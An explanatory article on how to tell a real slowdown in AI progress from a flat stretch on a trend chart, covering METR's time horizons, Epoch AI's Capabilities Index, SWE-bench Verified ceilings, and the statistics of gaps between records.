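# Plateaus on trend charts: telling flat data from a pause in the underlying trend

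## What a flat stretch is, and four ways to explain it

A plateau on a trend chart is a flat or nearly flat stretch in data that had been rising. People use trend charts to follow changes that are slow, noisy or hard to observe directly, such as global warming or the growing abilities of AI systems. A plateau raises the question of whether the change itself has slowed. Climate scientists debated that question about the years after 1998, and AI researchers have debated it several times since 2023. The flat stretch alone is not enough to answer it, because quite different causes can produce the same line.

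A chart of the best score any AI system has reached on a test might climb for five years and then go eight months without a new high. Chance may explain the flat stretch, since better systems do not come out at even intervals. The test may have run out of hard questions, so a better system cannot score higher. A company may have built a better system and kept it private. Or progress may really have slowed.

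A good deal of money depends on which explanation of a flat stretch is right. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying one chart for signs that the boom is slowing down or speeding up. The chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models.

### Plotted data and the trend behind them

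The points on a chart are measurements, and the quantity they measure can change while the points stay flat. The post *a benchmark is a sensor* treats a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, as an instrument with a limited range. A test with 1,000 questions of roughly equal difficulty separates systems finely near that difficulty and hardly at all elsewhere. Spreading the questions over many difficulties widens the range but leaves fewer at each level, which makes the readings noisier. A flat reading could therefore mean either no change or change outside the test's range.

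The data and the trend therefore need separate terms. A plateau is a flat stretch in the plotted data, whatever its cause. The underlying trend is the long-run growth of the charted quantity. A slowdown is a fall in the trend's growth rate. A pause is a temporary halt in the trend; if growth never resumes, the trend has ended. The data look the same in both cases while the halt lasts, so anyone who calls it a pause or an end is making a forecast and needs some knowledge of the cause to support it.

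The claims that growth has stopped and that it has slowed also need different evidence. Stopping means a growth rate of zero, so a single new result that beats all earlier ones by clearly more than measurement error refutes it. The same result is only weak evidence against a slowdown, because a slower trend also produces new highs, though later or smaller ones. To show a slowdown, an analyst has to estimate the growth rate on both sides of a change point (a date at which the fitted trend changes slope) and show that the difference is too large to be noise. This takes longer. If results arrive at a steady rate with constant scatter, the error on a fitted slope shrinks with the 3/2 power of the time covered, so detecting a halving of a known growth rate takes a window about 1.6 times as long as detecting a complete stop.

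Searches for change points also raise false alarms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a procedure to flag sudden accelerations in AI progress and ran it on simulated histories in which the pace never changed. It flagged an acceleration in 38% of them on average. Searching for a slowdown carries the same kind of risk when an analyst picks its starting date after looking at the data.

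### Axes and steps

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in a fixed time, called its doubling time. If it starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it equals h₀ × 2^(t/d). Its base-2 logarithm is log₂ h₀ + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d when plotted against t. So on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, a straight line means the doubling time is constant, and the longer the doubling time, the shallower the line.

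A linear axis can make exponential growth look flat for years. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) rates AI models by the length of task they can manage. It puts GPT-2 (2019) at 2 seconds and o3 (2025) at 110 minutes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* puts GPT-4 (2023) at about 5 minutes, based on the paper's chart. On a linear axis tall enough for o3, the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 occupy the bottom twentieth of the chart and look like a plateau, even though task length doubled about seven times in that period.

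Logarithmic axes mislead in the other direction when growth is additive. A quantity that starts at 10 and gains 10 every year doubles after one year, again after two more and again after four more, so its line flattens on a logarithmic axis even though the yearly gain never changes. Whether growth has slowed can depend on the scale, so the sensible convention is to use the scale where the earlier trend was a straight line.

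A score with a maximum can also seem to level off while another measure of the same progress keeps rising. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple example in which a task consists of n independent steps and a model fails each one with probability ε. The model completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which equals one half when n is roughly 0.69/ε. A model that gets 90% of steps right can therefore complete a task of about 7 steps half the time, one that gets 99% right about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right about 693. A chart of accuracy per step shows a gain of nine points and then less than one, so it seems to level off, while a chart of task length shows two tenfold gains. The constant failure rate is a simplification, but the contrast between the charts does not depend on it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports later analyses in which the risk of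 failure appeared to fall as a task went on, and argues that comparing tasks of different lengths cannot show whether it really does.

Many AI charts are also frontier series, meaning that they plot only the best result so far. The line rises when a result sets a record, stays flat until the next record, and never falls. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a recent example from METR's chart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Plotted as a frontier series, the line stays flat for those two months and then doubles. Flat stretches are therefore normal on such charts, and only their length can be surprising.

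### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than how long a model can work alone, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts new results.

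Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. One of the harder ones, which takes about eight hours, is to write custom code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR timed professionals with around five years' experience on the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Where it lacked a usable human time, it relied on estimates, most often for the longest tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, the 228-task version of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

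Next, an AI agent (a model together with software that lets it use tools) attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. The researchers then fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 0 and 1:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, while h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, the formula gives a model a slightly better than one-in-three chance on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, and about a one-in-seven chance on a task eight times as long.

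Those chances are averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to fit the trend, a straight line through the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon plotted against its release date. For 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Estimates for single models are far less certain. Lee notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Much of that error is common to all models, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy or hard shifts every estimate the same way. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one model's value.

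The slope still depends on the tasks. When METR moved to the larger suite, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the set of models also changed slightly. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. A November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

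### How Epoch AI computes its Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI covers a similar span of years with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which doesn't involve timing anyone. The index gives each model a single score, estimated from many benchmarks. No single benchmark could cover those years, because AI systems soon master each new test and, as Second Thoughts points out, scores on its harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones.

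Models that have taken more than one test supply the link. Suppose that model A scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one. Model B has taken only the easy test and scored 50%; model C has taken only the hard one and scored 40%. A's two results show how far apart the tests lie, and they put C above A and A above B, although B and C have no test in common. Ho and colleagues do this for all models at once, again with a logistic curve:

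score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fitting program adjusts every C, D and α together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the recorded ones. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the public index uses 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. Since only differences between C and D matter, the scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

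The paper's estimates illustrate why scores on a single test flatten. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93% for them. Frontier capability has been rising by about 0.55 units a year. Another year at that pace would add less than three points to the predicted 93%.

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, and says that at the index's launch a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues also found that their capability estimates predict the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). A reader can therefore treat an ECI chart with an ordinary axis much like a time-horizon chart with a logarithmic axis, because steady progress looks straight on both. Only a change in the ECI's slope, not its value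 in points per year, indicates faster or slower progress. Because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, new results also shift the scores of old models slightly, and a shallow bend could in principle appear or vanish between editions of the index.

METR bases its measure of difficulty on how long tasks take humans, while Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the pattern of the models' own results. This difference makes the two charts useful checks on each other, but the check is limited because both rely on tests with clear right answers and on the models that the testers can access.

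### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations differ in what they imply about future results and about other evidence, including the inputs to progress (computing power, money and research labour). Changes in inputs can give a reason to expect a slowdown before it appears in the output. Ho and colleagues say slower growth in training compute, the computation used to build a model, is one thing that could bend their trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 figures, predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. But output doesn't always follow inputs. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found the company's models improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate without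 any acceleration in the growth of training compute.

In the table, a ceiling is the highest score or level that a measure can register reliably. More than one explanation can be true at once, for instance when scores on a test near its ceiling while a company is holding back its best model.

| Explanation | Next data points | Other measures | Inputs to progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | A record before long, on or near the old trend line | Keep rising, with their own gaps at other dates | Grow as before |
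| The measure | Bunch below the ceiling until someone adds harder tasks or repairs faulty ones | Keep rising if they have room at the top | Grow as before |
| Reporting | Few or none, then a jump towards the old line once publication resumes | Flatten if they rely on the same releases; private records keep rising | Grow as before, where outsiders can observe them |
| A real slowdown | Fall below the old line by a widening margin | Slow at about the same time, even with room at the top | Slow as well, or keep growing while each unit buys less progress |

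## Chance: how often a steady trend shows a gap between records

Even if AI systems improved at a steady average pace, their records would come at uneven intervals. Two rival companies may release their best models in the same week and then release nothing better for three months. The argument for chance is that the flat stretches people worry about on a frontier series are usually no longer than this unevenness would produce.

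### Records that arrive at random

In the simplest model, a record is equally likely to arrive on any day, however long ago the last one came. If the mean gap between records is m days, the chance of a record on a given day is 1/m, and the chance of getting through T days without one is (1 − 1/m) multiplied by itself T times. For gaps of weeks or months this is very close to

P(no record in T days) = exp(−T/m)

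The ECI provides real dates to try this on. The table lists every model from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5 that outscored all earlier models when it came out, with the dates and scores Epoch AI gave in September 2026.

| Date of record | Model | ECI | Days since the previous record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | – |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 40 |
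| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 34 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 38 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 84 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 96 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 104 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 16 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 55 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 58 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 61 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 42 |
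| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 23 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 56 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 28 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 49 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 47 |

The 17 dates span 831 days, so the 16 gaps average 52 days. With m = 52, the chance that a given gap reaches 120 days is exp(−120/52), or about 10%. The chance that all 16 gaps stay below 120 days is 0.90 to the 16th power, or about 19%. So the chance of at least one gap of 120 days or more is about 81%, even though the underlying pace never changes.

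### Picking out the longest gap afterwards

The 10% applies to a gap that someone chose before knowing its length. People usually ask about a chart because it has gone flat, so in effect they pick the longest gap and judge it as if it were typical.

By chance, a gap chosen in advance has a 5% probability of lasting more than 156 days, but for the longest of 16 gaps the 5% threshold is about 300 days. Following several charts raises this threshold further. Ten independent charts with the same pace would have about 160 gaps over those 27 months, and the longest would last about 290 days on average. Real AI charts share many of the same models, so their gaps overlap and the effective number is smaller, but a commentator who can choose among charts still has many chances to find a flat one.

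Even a reader who opens the chart on a random day will tend to land in a long gap, because long gaps cover more days. If records arrive at random, the gap around a random day lasts twice the mean gap on average, which is 104 days here rather than 52.

### Actual records are more regular than that

These calculations assume that records arrive at random, but the ECI dates suggest they don't. Under random arrival, the expected length of the longest of 16 gaps is m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16), or about 176 days. The longest actual gap, between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 104 days. In an earlier edition of the index, with data to June 2026, Epoch AI gives this gap as 98 days, which puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 25 March 2025 instead of 31 March. If 16 gaps divided 831 days at random, the longest would be 104 days or less only about 1.3% of the time, and 98 days or less about 0.5%.

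Short gaps are missing too. If records arrived at random, about four of the 16 gaps would be shorter than 16 days, but none was. The standard deviation of the gaps is 25 days, about half their mean, whereas random arrival would make the two equal. The gap containing a randomly chosen day lasted 63 days on average, compared with the 104 days expected under random arrival.

This is probably because companies plan their releases, and a company has little reason to replace its best model within days or to leave it unimproved for a year. OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records, so its release schedule accounts for much of the spacing between them.

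A slightly better model assumes that each record requires four consecutive stages of work, each ending at random after 13 days on average. The mean gap is still 52 days, but the spread is now half the mean, close to the real figure. The chance that a given gap reaches 120 days drops from 10% to about 2%, and the chance of at least one such gap among 16 drops from 81% to about 25%. In this model, the chance of a record in the next week rises as the wait grows, whereas with random arrivals it stays the same. A record is therefore overdue after 100 days, and every further week without one is evidence that something has changed. The change could still be in what companies release or in how well the index measures progress, rather than in progress itself.

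The ECI's regularity weakens the case for chance on this chart, though 16 gaps are not many to judge regularity from. Starting on 29 February 2024 also makes the records look more regular, because it leaves out the 352 days for which GPT-4 had led. If records arrived at random, averaging one every 52 days, about one gap in 900 would be that long.

### The summer of 2026

The next gap after those in the table lasted 84 days. It ended on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results for the model. A gap at least that long would occur about 20% of the time if records arrived at random and about 11% of the time under the four-stage model, so it is not very unusual in either case.

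Two strong models came out that summer without setting a record. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Epoch AI scored them at 161.1 and 161.6, below the standing record of 162.5. A frontier series includes only new records, so it omits both models.

The records that followed fit what chance would predict. By 16 September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra led the index at 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. The gap between those two records was at most 15 days, shorter than any in the table. The line Epoch AI had fitted to the records from September 2024 to June 2026 rises by 14 points a year and passes through about 165.5 in the first half of September, close to Astra's 166. With these two records added, the mean gap is still about 52 days.

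The series may already be longer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 9 November as the release date of Fable 5.2. If that model scores above Astra on the ECI, its release ended a gap of less than ten weeks.

### Thin records and large jumps

The gap lengths depend on some very narrow wins. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the ECI record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch AI's earlier edition lists them in the opposite order, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 and Fable 5 at 161.00. By September Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.8 points. The two scores' 90% intervals are each about six points wide and overlap almost entirely, so we can't tell which model is really ahead. Yet if Fable 5 had not counted as a record, the gaps of 47 and 84 days would have merged into one of 131 days, the longest since GPT-4's lead, and someone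 would probably have reported a plateau.

Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. Under a simple stricter rule that requires a gain of at least one point, 13 of the 17 records remain, the mean gap rises from 52 to 62 days, and the longest gap up to April 2026 rises from 104 to 113 days. A new gap is comparable with the old ones only if the same rule applies to both.

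Counting gaps is also a poor guide to speed on its own, because it ignores how much each new record adds. The three longest gaps in the table came one after another, between June 2024 and March 2025, yet over the first two, which lasted 180 days in total, the frontier climbed at about 26 points a year, nearly twice its later pace. Those two gaps ended with o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's early reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), and each raised the record by more than six points. In contrast, GPT-5 Pro arrived after an ordinary gap of 61 days and added 0.3 points.

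### A trend that wanders

The random-arrival model is about when results appear. Chance can also affect the underlying quantity, as when a production method fails or a research idea pays off sooner than anyone expected. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled this for the costs of 53 technologies with a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation σ. When costs trend downward, μ is negative. If yₜ is instead the logarithm of performance, a positive μ means improvement.

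The important feature is that shocks accumulate. After a bad year the technology carries on from its new, lower level and nothing pulls it back to the old line. Over t years the drift adds μt, while the shocks add up to a random amount with standard deviation σ√t. If the shocks are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance of no net gain is

P(no net gain after t years) = Φ(−μ√t/σ)

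where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Take μ = 0.10 and σ = 0.15 a year as an illustration, which means growth of about 10% a year with shocks somewhat larger than the yearly gain. The chance of no net gain is then 25% after one year and 7% after five.

Ordinary regression instead assumes that each year's deviation is temporary, so next year's value scatters around the same fixed line. This makes little difference over one or two years but a large one over longer periods, as the table shows for the same μ and σ. The last row assumes that half of each year's shock carries over into the following year.

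| Chance of no net gain after | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary scatter around a fixed line | 32% | 17% | 1% | about 1 in a million |
| Random walk, independent shocks | 25% | 17% | 7% | 2% |
| Random walk, correlated shocks | 25% | 21% | 12% | 5% |

An analyst who fits a straight line would put the chance of seeing no gain for five years at one in a hundred. If shocks accumulate and carry over from year to year, the chance is closer to one in eight.

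Positively correlated shocks lengthen flat stretches because a bad year makes another bad year more likely, so good years take longer to partly offset the bad ones. If shocks are independent, a good year is as likely after a bad year as at any other time. In the example, correlation makes the variance of the accumulated shocks eventually grow 1.8 times as fast as it would with independent shocks, although a single year is no more volatile.

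These chances are for net gains from the start of a period to its end. A frontier series stays flat only if no year in between beats the starting level either, which is less likely. For the random walk with independent shocks and one reading a year, a series that has just set a record has about a 2.5% chance of going five years without another. But a 20-year history contains many five-year windows, so the problem of picking the worst one afterwards applies here too.

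### How well the random walk forecast real technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting. They forecast costs from a past date, using only the data up to that date, and compared the forecasts with what happened. On average the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than a fitted line, especially over short horizons. After they rescaled the errors for each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast, errors from very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution. This is good evidence that shocks accumulate, and they could get it only by pooling the technologies, because many of the individual series had just 15 or 20 points.

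The version with independent shocks did not match the observed errors well enough. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by assuming a fairly strong positive correlation between one year's shock and the next, equally strong for every technology. Real cost histories therefore look more like the bottom row of the table than the middle one.

The price of solar modules had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980, one of the steadier long declines on record, but Farmer and Lafond still forecast a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. The simple formula with the illustrative values above gives 0.3% for the same 17 years. The two estimates can differ because solar's volatility need not match the illustrative σ, and because Farmer and Lafond's method also allows for correlated shocks and for error in estimating the drift from a short history.

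Some of the 53 histories also contained structural breaks, or lasting changes in the trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model these separately, but their forecast errors include them, and they concluded that breaks were neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. This supports assuming by default that a trend continues, though a slowdown in any particular case could still be real. A random walk can also look like a trend when there is none. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, which is consistent with no drift. Someone looking at a few decades of falling coal prices could easily have mistaken them for progress.

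Costs of physical technologies may not be a close guide to AI scores, and the ECI has too short a history to show whether its shocks persist. Epoch AI fits a straight line and treats the scatter around it as temporary, so its 90% prediction interval for the next record widens only from about 9 points in September 2026 to about 10 at the start of 2027. If shocks to AI progress persist as Farmer and Lafond found for costs, the true range widens faster than that, and the index could stay below the fitted line for a long time without any change in its average growth rate.

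## The measure: tests that have run out of hard tasks or contain faulty ones

When a new record is long overdue, chance is probably not the reason, but models may still be improving at the usual rate on a test that can no longer show it. This happens when models already solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, or when the problems they still fail are faulty and mark correct answers wrong. Models from rival companies then score within a few points of each other, and the chart goes flat however fast they are improving.

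### How steady improvement produces a flat score

A model that passes half the questions on a test has one-to-one odds of passing a typical question. In logistic models like those of METR and Epoch AI, steady improvement multiplies the odds by the same factor in every period, so it is easiest to follow in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of passing. Log-odds are measured in logits, and a gain of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

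Suppose also that a share f of the questions is faulty, so that nobody can pass them by answering correctly. The expected score is then

score = (1 − f) × σ(a)

where a is the model's ability in logits and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The table follows a model whose ability rises by one logit every six months, first on a sound test and then on one with 6% faulty questions.

| Month | Ability (logits) | Score, no faulty questions | Score, 6% faulty | Log-odds of the score with 6% faulty |
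| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 47% | −0.12 |
| 6 | 1 | 73% | 69% | 0.79 |
| 12 | 2 | 88% | 83% | 1.57 |
| 18 | 3 | 95% | 90% | 2.15 |
| 24 | 4 | 98% | 92% | 2.49 |
| 30 | 5 | 99% | 93% | 2.65 |

On the sound test, the first six months add 23 points and the last six add about one, although the model improves just as much in both. Plotting log-odds instead of scores turns this curve back into a straight line. On the faulty test, the log-odds level off too, as the last column shows. An analyst first has to divide each score by 0.94 to get the share of passable questions solved. The log-odds of those shares are again 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

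The repair works well in the middle of the scale but badly near the top. On a sound test with 500 questions, a model that scores 99.3% misses three or four. Getting one more or one fewer question right changes its estimated ability by 0.3 or 0.4 logits, or about two months of progress at this pace. The standard error of the estimate, 1/√(np(1 − p)) for n questions and a score of p, is 0.09 logits at a score of 50% and 0.55 at 99.3%.

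An error in the estimated share of faulty questions distorts the corrected chart more. If an analyst assumes 5% instead of the true 6%, the last two gains come out as 0.7 and 0.5 logits instead of one each, and progress seems to be slowing. If the analyst assumes 6.5%, the last gain comes out as 2.2 logits, and progress seems to be accelerating. An error of half a percentage point can therefore change the apparent trend, and few test makers know their share of faulty questions that precisely.

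The formula also assumes that difficulty is spread fairly evenly around one level. Suppose half the questions are easy and the other half are eight logits harder. At the same pace, a model takes a year to improve from 3 to 5 logits above the easy half, and its score moves from 48% to 52%. The score barely rises, even with about half the test unsolved, because almost no questions are at the difficulty the model is just learning to handle.

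A fitted curve becomes unreliable for similar reasons once a model has few failures left. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applies METR's approach to tasks a model must do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 had reached the top of four. The post describes the S-shaped fit as less appropriate for Astra and calls for longer tasks.

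### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives AI agents real problems from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests on their fixes. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 problems, rose from 4.4% to about 72% in roughly a year, according to Time's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*. The 72% score came from o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024.

Progress then looked much slower. In August 2025 Aaron Staley, commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), put the best score at 75%. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, had forecast 85% by the end of that month. Six months later the best models were still near 80%.

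In an audit published on 23 February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If honest solutions to all 82 fail and every other problem can be passed, the ceiling is 83.6%. At a score of 80%, the faulty problems could account for about four-fifths of the failures. The 85% in *AI 2027* was above that ceiling, so missing it is weak evidence of how well models could program.

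The ceiling may not explain the whole slowdown. Staley also said the best score was about 64% when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The table converts the later gains into logits per month for three assumed ceilings.

| Assumed ceiling | April to August 2025 (64% to 75%) | August 2025 to February 2026 (75% to about 80%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 83.6% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 81% | 0.30 | 0.31 |

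Without any correction for the ceiling, the monthly gain falls by nearly two-thirds. With the ceiling that the audit implies, it still falls by more than a third, and with a ceiling of 81% it doesn't fall at all. OpenAI found flaws in at least 59% of the audited problems, so a ceiling of 81% is possible, but it would require flaws in about 69% of them.

The starting point matters as much as the ceiling. Staley's 64% evidently leaves out o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released. If o3's 72% counts from December 2024, the best score rose by only three points in the eight months before August 2025 and by five in the six months after. The slowdown then comes at the beginning of 2025 instead, and no plausible ceiling removes it. Even with a ceiling of 81%, the corrected gain is about 4.9 logits in the year up to o3 and 2.3 in the following 14 months. Time attributes much of the early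 rise to better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its work. Those improvements may have been partly a one-off. The faulty problems explain well why scores bunch near 80%, but correcting for them doesn't make the benchmark's whole trend a straight line.

Later models have scored above the apparent ceiling of 84%. This is possible because a flawed test can reject most correct solutions and still accept the one that the project's own programmers wrote. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions. A model that saw the original fix in training could reproduce the name from memory, and OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Scores above 84% are therefore weak evidence of better programming, because memory or a lucky guess helps more than skill on most of the problems that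 separate 84% from 94%.

Training on the problems also makes the scores below the ceiling less reliable. Some of the rise from 75% to 80% may have come from models remembering answers, in which case the corrected figures in the table overstate progress. The faulty tests that OpenAI also found have the opposite effect of hiding improvement, so nobody can read the underlying trend from this benchmark after about the middle of 2025 without knowing the size of both effects.

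### METR's chart reaches the end of its tasks

METR had trouble estimating time horizons mainly because its suite had too few long tasks. Lee explains that estimating a model's horizon requires both tasks the model can solve and harder ones it can't. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

METR was already short of long tasks in December 2025, when it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR said it did not think the upper end reflected the model's real ability and blamed the lack of long tasks. The January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to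 31. METR reported that the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

In the same revision, METR also removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained an error or a model could easily pass without doing the work. A scoring error lowers the highest score a model can reach, while an exploitable task lets a model score above its real ability.

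Claude Opus 4.6 used up most of the new headroom within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, counts 19 software tasks in the suite that would take people over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five. With so few unsolved tasks left, the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower, a gap of nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

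In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalized steeper curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model's 50% point lies near the end of the available tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The mistake therefore lengthened the estimated horizons of recent models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, which made growth look slightly faster than it was. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR, or a little over a month of progress at a four-month doubling time.

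The same post tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Opus 4.6's results changed the most because it was closest to running out of hard tasks in the suite.

| Choice | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Standard method after the correction | Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 at about 9 hours |
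| Use another reasonable curve | Recent models up to 35% lower |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models 10–15% lower |
| Allow for errors in the task lengths | Frontier models perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

The second row depends almost entirely on four research-engineering tasks, which together account for nearly five hours. Opus 4.5 had solved each of them in half its attempts or fewer, while Opus 4.6 solved three every time and the fourth 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation work.

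The third row is stranger, because better results produce a shorter horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take people a few seconds, so an occasional slip on those tasks makes the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. One remedy METR tried was multiplying the predicted success rate by 0.995. This is the (1 − f) correction from the worked example with f at 0.5%, except that f here represents a model's careless errors rather than faulty tasks.

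All these choices shift the level of the horizon considerably, but they seem to affect the slope less. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas most of METR's own checks lowered them. The doubling time still changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short relative to short ones and so could hide some of the growth.

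On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, listed as "at least 16 hours", with its warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. If a series of better models had all been reported as "at least 16 hours", the chart would have been completely flat even though the models were improving.

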